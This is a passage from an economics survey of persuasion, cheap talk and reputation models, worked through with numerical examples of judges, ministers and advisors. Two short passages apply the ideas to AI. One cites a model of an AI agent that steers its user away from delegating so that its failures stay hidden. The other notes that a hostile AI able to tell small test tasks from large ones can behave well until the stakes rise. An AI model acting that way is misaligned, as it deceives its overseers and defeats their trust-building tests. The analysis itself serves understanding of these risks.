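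How much she gains depends on who has the evidence. Suppose each advisor has records proving θ with probability one half, independently of the other, and wants the limit to be either as high or as low as possible. A sceptical minister draws the correct inference from silence, while a trusting one treats it as no news and sets a limit of 0.5. Their expected losses are:

| Advisors | Sceptical minister | Trusting minister |
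|---|---|---|
| One who wants a high limit | 0.057 | 0.063 |
| Two who both want a high limit | 0.037 | 0.052 |
| One who wants a high limit and one who wants a low limit | 0.042 | 0.042 |

With opposed advisors, exactly one of them wants to reveal any given state, and he has the records half the time. Silence is therefore uninformative about θ, and the trusting minister is right to choose 0.5. The sceptical minister would prefer two advisors on the same side, because then either might produce the records when θ is high. Opposition is more valuable to a decision-maker who cannot interpret silence than to one who can. If both opposed advisors always have the records, even the trusting minister always learns θ.

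Competition adds nothing if only the company has tested the water, and it may discourage people from testing. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* considers experts who must invest in gathering evidence and can then hide it. An expert who has nothing favourable to show expects the decision-maker to hold it against him. He worries less about this if others may supply the missing facts, so he has less reason to investigate. When the experts' payoffs are linear in the decision-maker's beliefs, each expert investigates less as the others investigate more. The decision-maker may therefore prefer one biased expert to several, even if some of the others are biased in the opposite direction.

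### Rival investigations

Competition can also undo the prosecutor's strategy. Only 30 of the 60 defendants his investigation incriminated were guilty, so the judge was barely willing to convict. A defence lawyer who always wants an acquittal could commit to his own investigation. If he conclusively identifies one of the guilty defendants, only 29 of the remaining 59 are guilty, so the judge acquits all 59 and convictions fall from 60 to 1.

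Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica analysed this kind of competition in 2017. In equilibrium, the judge's beliefs must leave no advisor wanting to provide more information. If she thinks the probability of guilt is above 0 but below 0.5, the prosecutor can gain by investigating further. If she thinks it is at least 0.5 but below 1, the defence lawyer can gain by doing so. She must therefore end up certain whether each defendant is guilty, so she convicts the 30 guilty defendants and acquits the rest. A second prosecutor would not have this effect, because neither prosecutor would want to add anything to the original investigation.

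Gentzkow and Kamenica find that competing advisors never reveal strictly less than they would if they colluded, provided each can add any information he likes to what the others provide. Their result also assumes that the advisors choose their investigations simultaneously and do not randomise. If advisors cannot add information freely, competition can leave the decision-maker less informed. Suppose two factories share an outfall. One may be releasing acid and the other alkali, each with probability one half, and the water is harmful only if exactly one of them is. Each factory can test only its own discharge, and the minister will license the outfall only if she is at least 60 percent sure that the water is safe. If just one factory publishes its result, the probability of safety is still one half and she refuses. Neither factory gains by publishing alone, so both may stay silent, whereas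 a single owner of both would publish.

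## What the decision-maker can find out independently

A decision-maker without a second advisor may still have her own source of information, such as a judge's impression of the defendant in court. The proof that listening never hurts on average held the advisor's reporting rule fixed. But an advisor who expects her to have other information will change his rule, and this can leave her worse off than she would be without that information.

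### A judge with her own signal

Suppose the judge in the prosecutor example also receives a signal that points to guilt or innocence and is right 70 percent of the time in either case. Its errors are independent of the investigation's. The prosecutor knows how accurate the signal is but not which way it points.

The signal is useless to her on its own. A signal of guilt raises her probability of guilt from 0.3 to exactly 0.5, so she is right 70 percent of the time whether she follows the signal or acquits everybody.

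The signal still changes what the prosecutor must prove. Let *x* be the probability of guilt that the investigation alone would justify. A signal of innocence multiplies the odds of guilt by 3/7, so the judge convicts only if *x* is at least 0.7. A signal of guilt multiplies the odds by 7/3, so she convicts if *x* is at least 0.3.

The prosecutor does best to aim for 0.7. Out of 100 defendants, he incriminates all 30 who are guilty and about 13 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge convicts these 43 whatever her signal, and she is right about 87 defendants. If he investigated nothing and relied on her signal, he would get 42 convictions, 21 of guilty defendants and 21 of innocent ones. Her signal is worthless by itself, but it raises her accuracy from 70 to 87 percent because his evidence has to be strong enough for her to convict even when her signal points to innocence.

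Now suppose her signal is right 80 percent of the time. To be sure of a conviction he needs *x* = 0.8, and that plan would win only 0.3/0.8, or 37.5 percent of cases. But she now convicts at *x* = 0.2 if her signal points to guilt. His best investigation has a strong result that leaves *x* at 0.8 and a weak one that leaves it at 0.2. Out of 300 defendants, of whom 90 are guilty:

- The strong result covers 40 guilty and 10 innocent defendants, and she convicts all 50.
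- The weak result covers 50 guilty and 200 innocent defendants. Her signal points to guilt for 40 of each, and she convicts those 80.

She convicts 130 of the 300, or 43 percent, and is right about 240 of the 300, or 80 percent. She would have been right just as often by following her signal and ignoring the prosecutor.

Kolotilin (2018), in *Optimal information disclosure*, explains such a switch by treating the prior as a budget: the values of *x* must average 0.3 across all cases. If the signal has accuracy *p*, a result that leaves *x* at *p* always convicts, so it yields 1/*p* convictions per unit of budget. A result that leaves *x* at 1 − *p* convicts only if her signal agrees, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so it yields 2*p* per unit. The two yields are 1.43 and 1.40 at 70 percent accuracy, 1.25 and 1.60 at 80 percent, and equal at *p* = 1/√2, or about 0.707. With an 80 percent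 signal, leaving *x* at 0.2 for every defendant would use only 0.2 of the budget, so he uses the rest to raise one case in six to 0.8.

| Accuracy of her signal | Values of *x* he chooses | Convictions | Judge is right | Judge is right without him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0 and 0.5 | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 0 and 0.6 | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| 70% | 0 and 0.7 | 43% | 87% | 70% |
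| 75% | 0.25 and 0.75 | 44% | 75% | 75% |
| 80% | 0.2 and 0.8 | 43% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 0.1 and 0.9 | 39% | 90% | 90% |

When the judge's own signal is weak, the prosecutor has to convince her even when it points to innocence. When it points to guilt, she therefore has more evidence than she needs, and she gains from the surplus. When her signal is better, she is too hard to convince in most cases if it points to innocence, so the prosecutor gives her just enough evidence to convince her when it points to guilt. The better signal hurts her only because he changes his investigation in response. If he wrongly believed that her 80 percent signal was only 70 percent accurate, he would keep the earlier investigation and she would be right 91 percent of the time.

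It also matters that he can't see the 70 percent signal before designing the investigation. If he could, he would again win 60 percent of cases, and she would be right only 70 percent of the time.

In Kolotilin's example, a school designs its grades to get a student hired by an employer who also interviews the student. The prior probability that the student is good is 0.2. As the interview's accuracy rises from 50 to 71 percent, the chance of a hire falls from 40 to 28 percent. It then rises to 32 percent at an accuracy of 80 percent, but the employer's gain from hiring drops to zero as soon as accuracy passes 71 percent. Kolotilin suggests that employers may benefit from unreliable interviews because these lead schools to give more informative grades.

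### Designing one message for many possible listeners

With more than two states, the advisor can also choose which cases to leave to the listener's own judgement. Guo and Shmaya (2019), in *The Interval Structure of Optimal Disclosure*, consider an online platform that wants a customer to buy a product. The product's quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and she buys only if she expects it to be at least 3/4. If she had no information of her own, the platform would reveal only whether quality was above 1/2. It would sell half the time, and she would gain nothing on average.

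Suppose instead that she has privately received good or bad news, and that the chance of good news equals the quality. The platform's best policy puts products of quality between about 0.66 and 0.88 in one group, which she buys whether her news is good or bad. A second group contains products between 0.45 and 0.66 and those above 0.88, and she buys from it only if her news is good. The platform now sells 45 percent of the time.

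The platform loses few sales by pooling the best products with mediocre ones. A customer with bad news thinks the best qualities unlikely, so removing them from the first group hardly weakens its appeal to her. A customer with good news values them highly and will accept many mediocre products for the chance of getting one. The customer with good news also gains from the first group, because it is better than it needs to be to persuade her. Guo and Shmaya prove that nested ranges of this kind are optimal whenever higher quality makes better news more likely. In a generalised version of the example, the platform treats both customers alike if their private news is weak and separates them once it is accurate enough.

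The listener may instead know privately how demanding she is. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) ask whether an advisor should then question each listener and tailor the information to her answer. When she has two possible actions and payoffs are linear in the state, a single public report can achieve everything that tailoring can. They show that this no longer holds when she has more than two actions.

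They also find that, for many common distributions of listeners, the advisor does best to reveal the exact state when it is below some cut-off and otherwise to say only that it is above the cut-off. Suppose quality is again uniform, and the customer buys if the quality she expects exceeds a threshold that only she knows. The threshold is most likely to be near 0.5, and values closer to 0 or 1 are steadily less likely. The seller should then publish the exact quality when it is below 0.23 and otherwise say only that it is higher. He makes a sale 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if he reveals everything or nothing.

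If the advisor knew that the buyer's threshold was 0.6, he would tell her only whether quality was above 0.2. She would buy four times out of five and gain nothing, because products above 0.2 are worth 0.6 on average, the same as her threshold. Under the policy for unknown thresholds, the pooled products average 0.61, so she gains a little. Keeping her threshold private does not always get her more information, but Kolotilin and colleagues find in a draft that the advisor tends to reveal more when sceptical listeners are more likely.

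### Cheap talk when the listener knows something

An advisor who cannot commit in advance to how he will report is credible only when lying would move the decision too far from the one he wants. A decision-maker with her own information is less likely to be misled that far, so her information can weaken his reason to tell the truth.

Moreno de Barreda (2024), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, illustrates this with three equally likely states, 0, 1/2 and 1, and an expert who wants an action 1/3 above the state. If the listener has no information of her own, the expert can credibly tell her whether the state is 0. When it is 0, he wants her to choose 1/3, and the 0 she chooses if he tells the truth is closer to that than the 3/4 she chooses if he lies. Her expected loss is 1/24, or about 0.042.

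Suppose the decision-maker now receives a signal that identifies the state 70 percent of the time and is otherwise off by one step. If the expert lies in state 0, the signal will usually lower her action to 1/2, and otherwise to 0.65. His expected loss is 0.05 from lying, compared with 0.11 from telling the truth. He would always lie, so he can no longer convey anything. She is left with only her signal, and her loss rises to 0.071.

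The decision-maker's information affects the expert in two ways. It moves her action closer to the truth on average, which makes exaggeration safer. It also makes her response less predictable, especially after a vague message that leaves her relying on her signal. A risk-averse expert dislikes this unpredictability, so the second effect favours precise messages. With squared-error losses, Moreno de Barreda proves that the first effect is strong enough to end all communication if the expert's bias is close enough to 1/4. A sufficiently accurate signal does the same at any bias. The second effect can outweigh the first if the expert is much more averse to large errors. With losses that grow as the sixth power of the error, Moreno de Barreda finds a case in which communication is possible only if the decision-maker has a signal.

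In the running example, suppose the minister has her own estimate of θ, which is equally likely to be off by any amount up to 0.5 in either direction. Without this estimate, the toxicologist's report divides the scale at 0.3. With it, he prefers to say "high" at θ = 0.3, because her estimate will pull the limit down. The cut therefore moves to 0.2, where he is again indifferent between "low" and "high", and the report becomes less informative. Her expected loss with both the estimate and the report is 0.026, compared with 0.031 with his advice alone and 0.042 with her estimate alone. If he had kept the cut at 0.3, her loss would have been 0.020, so his reaction cancels more than half of the benefit of her estimate. Once her estimate is always within 0.3 of the truth, he can tell her nothing.

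With a bias of 0.05, having her own signal can leave the decision-maker worse off overall. Cheap talk alone gives three intervals, with cuts at 0.13 and 0.47, and a loss of 0.0159. Moreno de Barreda adds a signal whose error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3. The cuts fall to 0.09 and 0.39, and the loss rises slightly, to 0.0162, even though the decision-maker now has a second source of information. The signal leaves her better off only if its standard deviation is below about 0.17.

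These comparisons cover only equilibria in which the expert's messages sort the states into intervals. Other equilibria may exist, because the decision-maker's response now depends on the true state as well as on the message. Guo and Shmaya cite a 2009 paper in which Ying Chen finds equilibria without the usual ordering when the decision-maker has her own signal.

The form of the listener's knowledge matters too. In Ernest Lai's 2014 model, she knows only whether the state is above or below a private cut-off. Moreno de Barreda notes that Lai's expert also becomes less willing to inform the listener, yet the listener always gains on balance. Moreno de Barreda also describes a 2016 two-state model by Junichiro Ishida and Takashi Shimizu, in which the parties disagree only when both are unsure of the state. An expert who is no better informed than the listener then conveys nothing, because his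 report matters only if it contradicts what she knows, and the contradiction makes them both unsure. In earlier models, the listener's private information could help communication, for instance when the expert wanted to appear honest and she could check his statements against it.

### Research the decision-maker must pay for

The judge may have no signal of her own but may be able to order inquiries after seeing the prosecutor's evidence. In *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, Matysková and Montes (2021) let the decision-maker acquire as much or as little information as she likes. In their main example, acquiring information lowers her payoff by λ times the expected reduction in her uncertainty, measured by entropy.

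Suppose a correct verdict is worth 1 to the judge and a wrong one 0. She convicts without further research only if her probability of guilt is at least

*t* = e^(1/λ) / (1 + e^(1/λ)).

She acquits without research if it is at most 1 − *t*, and between these values she pays for more information. The prosecutor never leaves her in between. Any research she would do there, he could do for her at no cost, so he loses nothing by including it in his own investigation. He then does best with an investigation that leaves her either certain of innocence or at exactly *t*:

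| Price of information, λ | Cost of fully settling a 50–50 question | Probability needed to convict, *t* | Convictions | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research impossible | – | 0.50 | 60% | 70% |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.62 | 48% | 82% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 41% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 34% | 96% |

The decision-maker never does any research, but being able to do it protects her. At λ = 2 this is true even though she would not think the research worth doing at her prior of 0.3.

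Matysková and Montes prove that, with two states and two actions, cheaper information never hurts the decision-maker, provided the advisor gains from persuasion at every price. The 80 percent signal did hurt the judge, but she could not choose how much to learn from it. Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier found in 2020 that a decision-maker may also prefer worse access to information when she can only buy a test of fixed accuracy for a fixed fee.

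With more actions, even flexible research can leave the decision-maker worse off. In another of Matysková and Montes's examples, the state is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the decision-maker chooses a whole number from −2 to 2. She wants to choose twice the state, while the advisor wants her to match it. Both have squared-error losses. If research is impossible, the advisor makes her 7/8 sure of the state, which leaves her just willing to choose −1 or +1 instead of −2 or +2. Her expected loss is then 2.

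If she can do research, evidence this strong would make her want to find out more and perhaps choose an extreme, so the advisor tells her less. At λ = 15 he makes her only 84 percent sure and her loss is 2.25, while at λ = 6 he makes her 79 percent sure and her loss is 2.67. A modest improvement in her access to information therefore hurts both parties. But if λ falls slightly below 6, she would always research until she was ready to choose an extreme. The advisor can then only help her choose the right one, so he reveals everything and her loss drops to zero.

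In cheap talk, the prospect that the decision-maker will do her own research encourages the expert to be vague. Moreno de Barreda shows that for biases between 1/12 and 1/4, there is a range of prices at which the expert says less than he would if her information were free. At these prices, she buys information only after the high message, which is the vaguer one. Her research makes that message safer for an expert near the boundary between the high and low messages.

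Suppose the minister has to pay 0.01 for the estimate accurate to within 0.5. The toxicologist's cut falls to 0.19. The estimate is not worth the fee after a low report, but it reduces her expected loss by 0.022 after a high report, so she buys it then. Her expected loss, including the fee, is 0.035, compared with 0.031 if she could not buy the estimate. She would do better to promise not to buy it, but the toxicologist would not believe her, because she would want to break the promise after a high report.

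## Unknown motives, reputation and later betrayal

So far, the minister has known what the toxicologist wants. If she doesn't, making him declare his interests may not improve his advice, because he can exaggerate further to offset any discount she applies, as Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008) point out in *Clearly Biased Experts*. American law requires such declarations from lobbyists and investment advisors.

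Suppose that his bias in the running example is 0.3, upwards or downwards with equal probability, and only he knows which. He says "high" or "low", and the minister sets a limit of 0.66 after "high" and 0.34 after "low". He picks the message that leads to the limit closer to the one he wants, so he says "high" when θ is above 0.2 if his bias is upwards, and when θ is above 0.8 if it is downwards. Her limits equal the average θ after each message, so they are her best responses and this is an equilibrium. Her expected loss is 0.058. If he has to declare the direction of his bias, his advice conveys no information about θ, because a known bias of 0.3 is too large for cheap talk to be informative, and her loss rises to 0.083.

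Secrecy helps because "low" might come from a downward-biased advisor who has seen a fairly high θ, so the minister doesn't cut the limit too far when she hears it. An upward-biased advisor who sees a very low θ can then accept the result. With a bias of 0.1, declaring the direction still raises the minister's loss, from 0.026 to 0.031. Chakraborty and Harbaugh cite a 2008 paper in which Ming Li and Kristóf Madarász find that disclosure always hurts communication when the direction of the bias is uncertain. Other papers find that disclosure can hurt when only the size of the bias is uncertain.

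The same problem can arise when the advisor also doesn't know the direction of the conflict. In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), an expert and the person he advises disagree about how strongly to respond to demand, which neither has observed. His incentive to distort depends only on the conflict he expects. If the conflict is equally likely to be 0.3 in either direction, he expects none on average and can tell the truth. A public forecast that settled the direction would help her predict demand, but she would lose his advice.

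### Friends and enemies

If the minister cannot find out the advisor's motives directly, she has to judge them from his record. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies advisors who become credible by providing accurate information, and asks when they benefit from exploiting that credibility. An advisor with hostile aims may tell the truth now so that the minister believes him when he lies later.

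Suppose a decision maker consults the same advisor in two rounds. He is equally likely to be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who gains whatever she loses. In each round the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The advisor knows the state, and she learns it after acting. Her loss is the squared error multiplied by the stakes, which are 1 in the first round and 10 in the second. His *reputation* is her current probability that he is a friend.

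The second round is the last, so an enemy has no reason to protect his reputation. If his reputation λ is above 1/2, he always lies. The decision maker's action is then a fraction λ of the way from the true state to the false one he reports, and he gains 10λ². If she already knows he is an enemy, she ignores him and chooses 1/2, and he gains 10/4, or 2.5.

Let *t* be the probability that an enemy tells the truth in the first round. She then expects a report to be true with probability (1 + *t*)/2, and a true report raises his reputation to 1/(1 + *t*). His total gains are:

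- from the truth, [(1 − *t*)/2]² + 10/(1 + *t*)²
- from a lie, [(1 + *t*)/2]² + 2.5.

He must be indifferent between them. If enemies always told the truth, a true report would earn him no extra trust and he would rather lie. If they always lied, a single true report would make her certain he was a friend, and he would rather tell the truth. Setting the two totals equal gives

*t* = 10 [1/(1 + *t*)² − 1/4],

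and the solution is *t* = 0.753. An enemy therefore tells the truth about 75 percent of the time in the first round. If he does, he always lies in the second.

A true first report raises the advisor's reputation only from 0.50 to 0.57. The decision maker's expected loss over both rounds is 2.56, compared with 2.75 without an advisor, and most of the improvement comes from the small decision.

The result depends on the ratio of the stakes. With first-round stakes of 1:

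| Second-round stakes | Enemy tells the truth at first | Reputation after a true report | Reduction in her second-round loss if she then uses his advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6% | 0.94 | 78% |
| 1 | 32% | 0.76 | 26% |
| 10 | 75% | 0.57 | 2% |
| 100 | 96% | 0.51 | less than 0.1% |

When more is at stake later, an enemy has more reason to be truthful now, so the decision maker learns less about an adviser from honest advice. A good initial reputation has the same effect. If she starts out 60 percent sure that the adviser is a friend, and the stakes are 1 in the first round and 10 in the second, an enemy always tells the truth in the first round, so she learns nothing about his motives.

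A longer record helps, but less than its length suggests. Suppose ten rounds with stakes of 1 come before the round with stakes of 10. An enemy has to forgo more small gains to reach the last round undetected, so he tells the truth only 54 percent of the time in the first round and 69 percent in the second. If he tells the truth in both, he does so for certain in the next eight. Those eight reports therefore don't help distinguish a friend from an enemy, and the adviser's reputation stays at the 0.73 it reached after two true reports.

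### Lies that pass for mistakes

The enemy in this example can lie only once, because the decision maker always discovers the lie. Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque showed in 1992 that if advisors' own information is sometimes wrong, an enemy can lie, keep some of his reputation and rebuild it, because a false report may be an honest mistake.

For example, suppose that advisors' information is right 80 percent of the time and that enemies misreport theirs half the time. A friend's reports are then right 80 percent of the time and an enemy's 50 percent. One false report lowers an advisor's reputation from 0.50 to 0.29, but two correct ones bring it back to 0.51. An enemy can repeat this cycle several times, but not forever. Martin Cripps, George Mailath and Larry Samuelson showed in 2004 that when the evidence about a player's conduct is noisy, others eventually learn what kind of player he is.

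### A good advisor who lies

Sobel, and Bénabou and Laroque, assumed that a friend always tells the truth. Morris (2001) drops this assumption in *Political Correctness* and finds that a well-meaning advisor may lie to avoid looking biased. His example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a mistaken policy. If she says so, policymakers may think she is racist and discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend the policy even if she cares only about getting decisions right.

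In the model, a good advisor has the same aims as the decision-maker, and a bad one always wants a higher action. Suppose the toxicologist's data are right 80 percent of the time, the discharge is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and half of all toxicologists are biased towards "safe". The minister's best action equals the probability that the discharge is safe. Suppose also that biased toxicologists hardly care about the second decision, so they always say "safe" in the first round.

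If good toxicologists report honestly, the minister chooses 0.6 after "safe" and 0.2 after "harmful". A toxicologist who says "harmful" must be good, so his reputation rises from 0.50 to 1. Saying "safe" lowers a toxicologist's reputation to 0.17 if he turns out to be wrong, and to 0.44 even if he turns out to be right.

A good toxicologist whose data point to "safe" therefore has a reason to say "harmful". If the first-round stakes are 1, the lie raises that round's expected loss by 0.32. But it also makes the minister trust him more in the second round, which lowers the expected loss by 0.026 for each unit of second-round stakes. Once the second decision matters more than about twelve times as much as the first, he lies rather than reporting honestly.

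Morris proves that if a good advisor cares enough about the future, no informative equilibrium exists in the first round. The more often good advisors avoid the suspect message, the more it damages the reputation of anyone who uses it. Eventually bad advisors avoid it too, and the messages carry no information.

He distinguishes three effects of letting a decision-maker judge an advisor by past advice. Bad advisors give less biased advice (the *discipline effect*), the decision-maker learns which advisors are good (the *sorting effect*), and good advisors become less sincere (the *political correctness effect*). Any of these can dominate, so the decision-maker might do better to promise to ignore the advisor's record, if she could keep the promise.

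Discipline can also hinder sorting. In the friend-and-enemy example with stakes of 1 and 10, the enemy's restraint lowers her expected loss in the first round by 0.14 but leaves her almost as unsure about him as before. If the enemy always lied in the first round, that round's advice would be worthless, but she would learn that he was an enemy. Her total expected loss would be 1.5, compared with 2.56 when he shows restraint.

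### Wanting to look competent

An advisor with no stake in the decision may still want to look well informed. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) study an expert who cares only about how able he appears once the truth is known. They find that he can almost never report everything he knows.

Suppose experts are right either 60 or 90 percent of the time, with equal probability, and don't know which kind they are, so their average accuracy is 75 percent. The minister already thinks the discharge is 80 percent likely to be harmful, but an expert's data suggest that it is safe. He now puts the probability of harm at 57 percent, so "harmful" is still the report more likely to prove correct. If the minister expects honest reports, he says "harmful" and conceals evidence that would have lowered her estimate to 57 percent. With two states, honest reporting is possible only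 if neither state has a prior probability above the experts' average accuracy.

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's main examples with richer information, experts also shade their reports towards what people already expect, because an extreme forecast suggests poor information. Experts who know their own ability may instead exaggerate, if the listener expects them to report their overall estimate. Adding more experts doesn't solve the problem, because under the paper's assumptions about payoffs, each expert has the same incentives as if he were the only one, even if he cares about his standing relative to the others.

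Rewards for accuracy also depend on what listeners expect of experts. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) models experts who may follow either their evidence or their private leanings. When those leanings are hidden, a correct report improves an expert's reputation more the more likely listeners think experts are to follow the evidence, and not at all if listeners expect no expert to do so.

Concern for reputation can even leave an honest advisor without clients. Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki showed this in 2003 with a model of a car mechanic. Some mechanics always replace the engine, while a good mechanic wants to do the repair the car needs. Motorists can see a mechanic's past repairs but not whether they were necessary. When his reputation is so bad that motorists are close to leaving, a good mechanic avoids replacing engines even when they need replacing. Motorists foresee this and stop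 coming, so he has no chance to prove himself.

### When the record depends on the listener

The mechanic's record stops growing when customers stop hiring him, and an advisor can also exploit this. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an AI agent whose user must delegate a task to see whether the agent succeeds. An agent that expects to fail can therefore protect its record by getting her to refuse to delegate.

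Following a warning, by contrast, can prevent anyone from learning whether it was correct. If the toxicologist says that ordinary filters will fail and the company installs much better ones, clean water afterwards doesn't show whether he was right. Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation without a Control Group*, study an adviser who warns successive teams that their projects may be unusually difficult. A team can use the standard method, which fails exactly when the warning is correct, or an expensive method that always works. When a team chooses the expensive method, the only evidence about the warning comes from an occasional outside review.

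The adviser in their model doesn't know her own ability. In the equilibrium they construct, she lets one team test her warning and, if this improves her reputation, withholds the next project. The incoming team then cannot learn the standard method by watching its predecessors, so when projects resume, it finds the expensive method more attractive and her warning goes largely untested. If her ability is low, the occasional reviews eventually end this protection, though it can last a long time. The result comes from a numerical example and shows only that such behaviour is possible.

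A record can also mislead because it leaves out lies that nobody detected. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, consider an online seller whose honesty score counts every admitted defect but only the lies that come to light. If he lies about a fraction *u* of his bad products and buyers or inspectors detect a fraction γ of those lies, his score settles at

(1 − *u*)/(1 − *u* + γ*u*).

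A seller who lies about half of his bad products, with 30 percent of the lies detected, has a score of 0.77 instead of 0.50. In their main example, where 30 percent of products are good, lying about half of the bad ones is also his best policy. If buyers take the score at face value, he makes a sale 42 percent of the time. If they allowed for undetected lies, he could do no better than the 30 percent he would get by being honest.

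### Long relationships

An advisor with many future clients has a lot to lose from a damaged reputation. *Persuasion for the Long Run* (2024), by James Best and Daniel Quigley, examines whether this incentive can replace the commitment that Bayesian persuasion requires. According to Arcaklioglu and Eksin's summary, long-run reputational incentives generally cannot fully substitute for commitment.

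Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, shows how much a seller can cheat and still keep his reputation. The seller deals with a long series of buyers, who each decide whether to trust him. Every seller gains by cheating a buyer who trusts him, but honesty costs some sellers less than others. Suppose a buyer gains as much from honest treatment as he loses from being cheated, so he will trust a seller who is honest at least half the time. A sale is worth 1 to the seller before the cost of honesty. If buyers know that honesty costs him 0.8, he can average at most 0.2 per buyer, even if he is very patient. If they think his cost might be only 0.2, the same seller can average up to 0.53.

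In the equilibrium that achieves this, the high-cost seller repeatedly builds a reputation by imitating the low-cost one and then exploits it. Over the long run, he cheats at least half of the buyers who trust him. Buyers learn about his cost slowly enough that he can recover from each betrayal. This equilibrium is the best one for the seller, but in some others nobody trusts him.

A reputation for keeping one's word can guarantee more. Fudenberg, Gao and Pei's *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020) studies a firm that announces what it will do before each customer decides whether to buy. The firm may be an honest type that always does what it announces, and customers can see whether it has kept its word in the past. It may still do badly if customers treat a promise of high quality as a sign of dishonesty, because an honest firm then avoids such promises and customers never learn that it would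 have kept them.

This trap disappears if customers think there is always a small chance that the firm has only one option. An honest firm then sometimes has no choice but to promise high quality, so the promise alone cannot ruin its reputation. Each time it keeps a promise that a customer doubted, its reputation improves, so customers can doubt it only a limited number of times. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium, a sufficiently patient firm then earns nearly as much as if it could commit to its best action in each situation.

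### What a good record proves when the stakes rise

An unbroken record of true reports is evidence that an advisor is a friend only to the extent that an enemy would probably have sent a false report by then. In the two-round example, an enemy's first report is true 75 percent of the time, so a true first report multiplies the odds that the advisor is a friend by only 1/0.753, or 1.33. The same calculation applies when someone tests an AI system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones, if the system can tell the small tasks from the large ones and might have hostile aims.

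In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model, a seller's best strategy depends on whether the stakes change. He gains nothing by alternating between honesty and exploitation if demand is steady and his score adjusts slowly, but he can gain from doing so if demand is seasonal. In their simulations, the seller builds up his score as demand rises and exploits it at the peak, which increases his sales by up to 5.4 percent.

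The decision-maker can partly protect herself by concealing the stakes. Suppose one of the two decisions has stakes of 1 and the other 10, but the advisor cannot tell which comes first. An enemy then behaves as if the stakes were equal and tells the truth in the first round only 32 percent of the time. A true report raises his reputation to 0.76. Her total expected loss is 2.37, compared with 2.56 if he knew the large decision came second and 2.64 if he knew it came first. The small decision must look as important as the large one, since an enemy who recognised the small one would go back to telling the truth 75 percent of the time.

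## Different prior beliefs and what the advisor knows about the listener

Nearly all the models so far give the advisor and the decision-maker the same prior. In practice people often disagree openly before any evidence comes in, as politicians and civil servants do about what a new policy will achieve. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, study an advisor who can commit to an investigation but whose prior differs from the decision-maker's. Each knows the other's prior and thinks every state is possible. They also agree on how likely each result of the investigation is in each state.

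### One investigation, two opinions

Suppose the judge's prior that a defendant is guilty is still 0.3, but the prosecutor's is 0.6. He runs the same investigation as before, which incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge puts the probability of an incriminating result, and so of a conviction, at 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6. The prosecutor puts it at 0.6 + 0.4 × 3/7, or about 0.77. After an incriminating result, she thinks the probability of guilt is 0.5 and he thinks it is about 0.78.

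Alonso and Câmara show that we can work out her posterior from his without knowing anything about the investigation. For each state, multiply his posterior by the ratio of her prior to his, then divide by the sum of these products over all states:

*q*ᴿ(θ) = *q*ˢ(θ) *r*(θ) / Σ *q*ˢ(θ′) *r*(θ′), where *r*(θ) = *p*ᴿ(θ)/*p*ˢ(θ).

Here *p* is a prior and *q* is a posterior. R marks the decision-maker (receiver) and S the advisor (sender). With two states, the formula means that the ratio of the advisor's odds to the decision-maker's never changes. The prosecutor starts with 3 to 2 odds of guilt and the judge with 3 to 7, so the prosecutor's odds are 3.5 times the judge's. After the incriminating result, the judge's odds are 1 to 1 and the prosecutor's are 3.5 to 1.

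The disagreement changes only how often the prosecutor expects each result, and gives him no new ways to influence the judge. His best investigation also stays the same, because her prior and threshold determine how many innocent defendants he can incriminate before she stops convicting.

Because their priors differ, the prosecutor and the judge each expect the evidence, on average, to move the other's belief toward their own. The prosecutor expects the judge's posterior to average 0.77 × 0.5, or about 0.39, which is above the judge's prior. The judge expects the prosecutor's posterior to average 0.6 × 0.78, or about 0.47, which is below the prosecutor's prior.

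### Gaining from disagreement alone

When the decision-maker's action equals her expectation of the state, an advisor who shares her prior, wants the highest possible action and values each increase equally cannot gain from any reporting rule. If their priors differ, he can usually gain from some rule. For example, if he thinks she underestimates the state, he expects her action to rise on average when she learns the truth.

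He can often gain even if she is more optimistic than he is. In Alonso and Câmara's example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to put as much effort as possible into a new project. Her effort equals the benefit she expects from it, and they hold these priors:

| Benefit of the project | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

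With no evidence, her effort is 1.7. The politician expects the benefit to be only 1.1, so he doesn't want a pilot study that reveals everything. His best pilot reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, her effort falls to 1.5. If it isn't, she thinks 2 is five times as likely as 1, and her effort rises to 1.83. She gives this second result a probability of 0.6, but he gives it 0.9, so he expects an average effort of 1.80. He expects the pilot to leave her thinking that the benefit is probably 2, although he thinks it is probably 1.

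Whether this works depends on the ratio of his prior to hers in each state, which here is 8.5, 0.25 and 0.1. Alonso and Câmara prove that an advisor with these preferences gains unless the ratio is the same in every state, which means they agree, or falls in a straight line as the state rises. With two states, any falling ratio makes a straight line, so he cannot gain from a listener who is more optimistic than he is. With three or more states, a straight line would be a coincidence. He can then gain from persuasion for almost every pair of priors, even if his payoff is exactly the opposite of the listener's, under mild conditions, the main one being that her action depends only on her expectation of some quantity.

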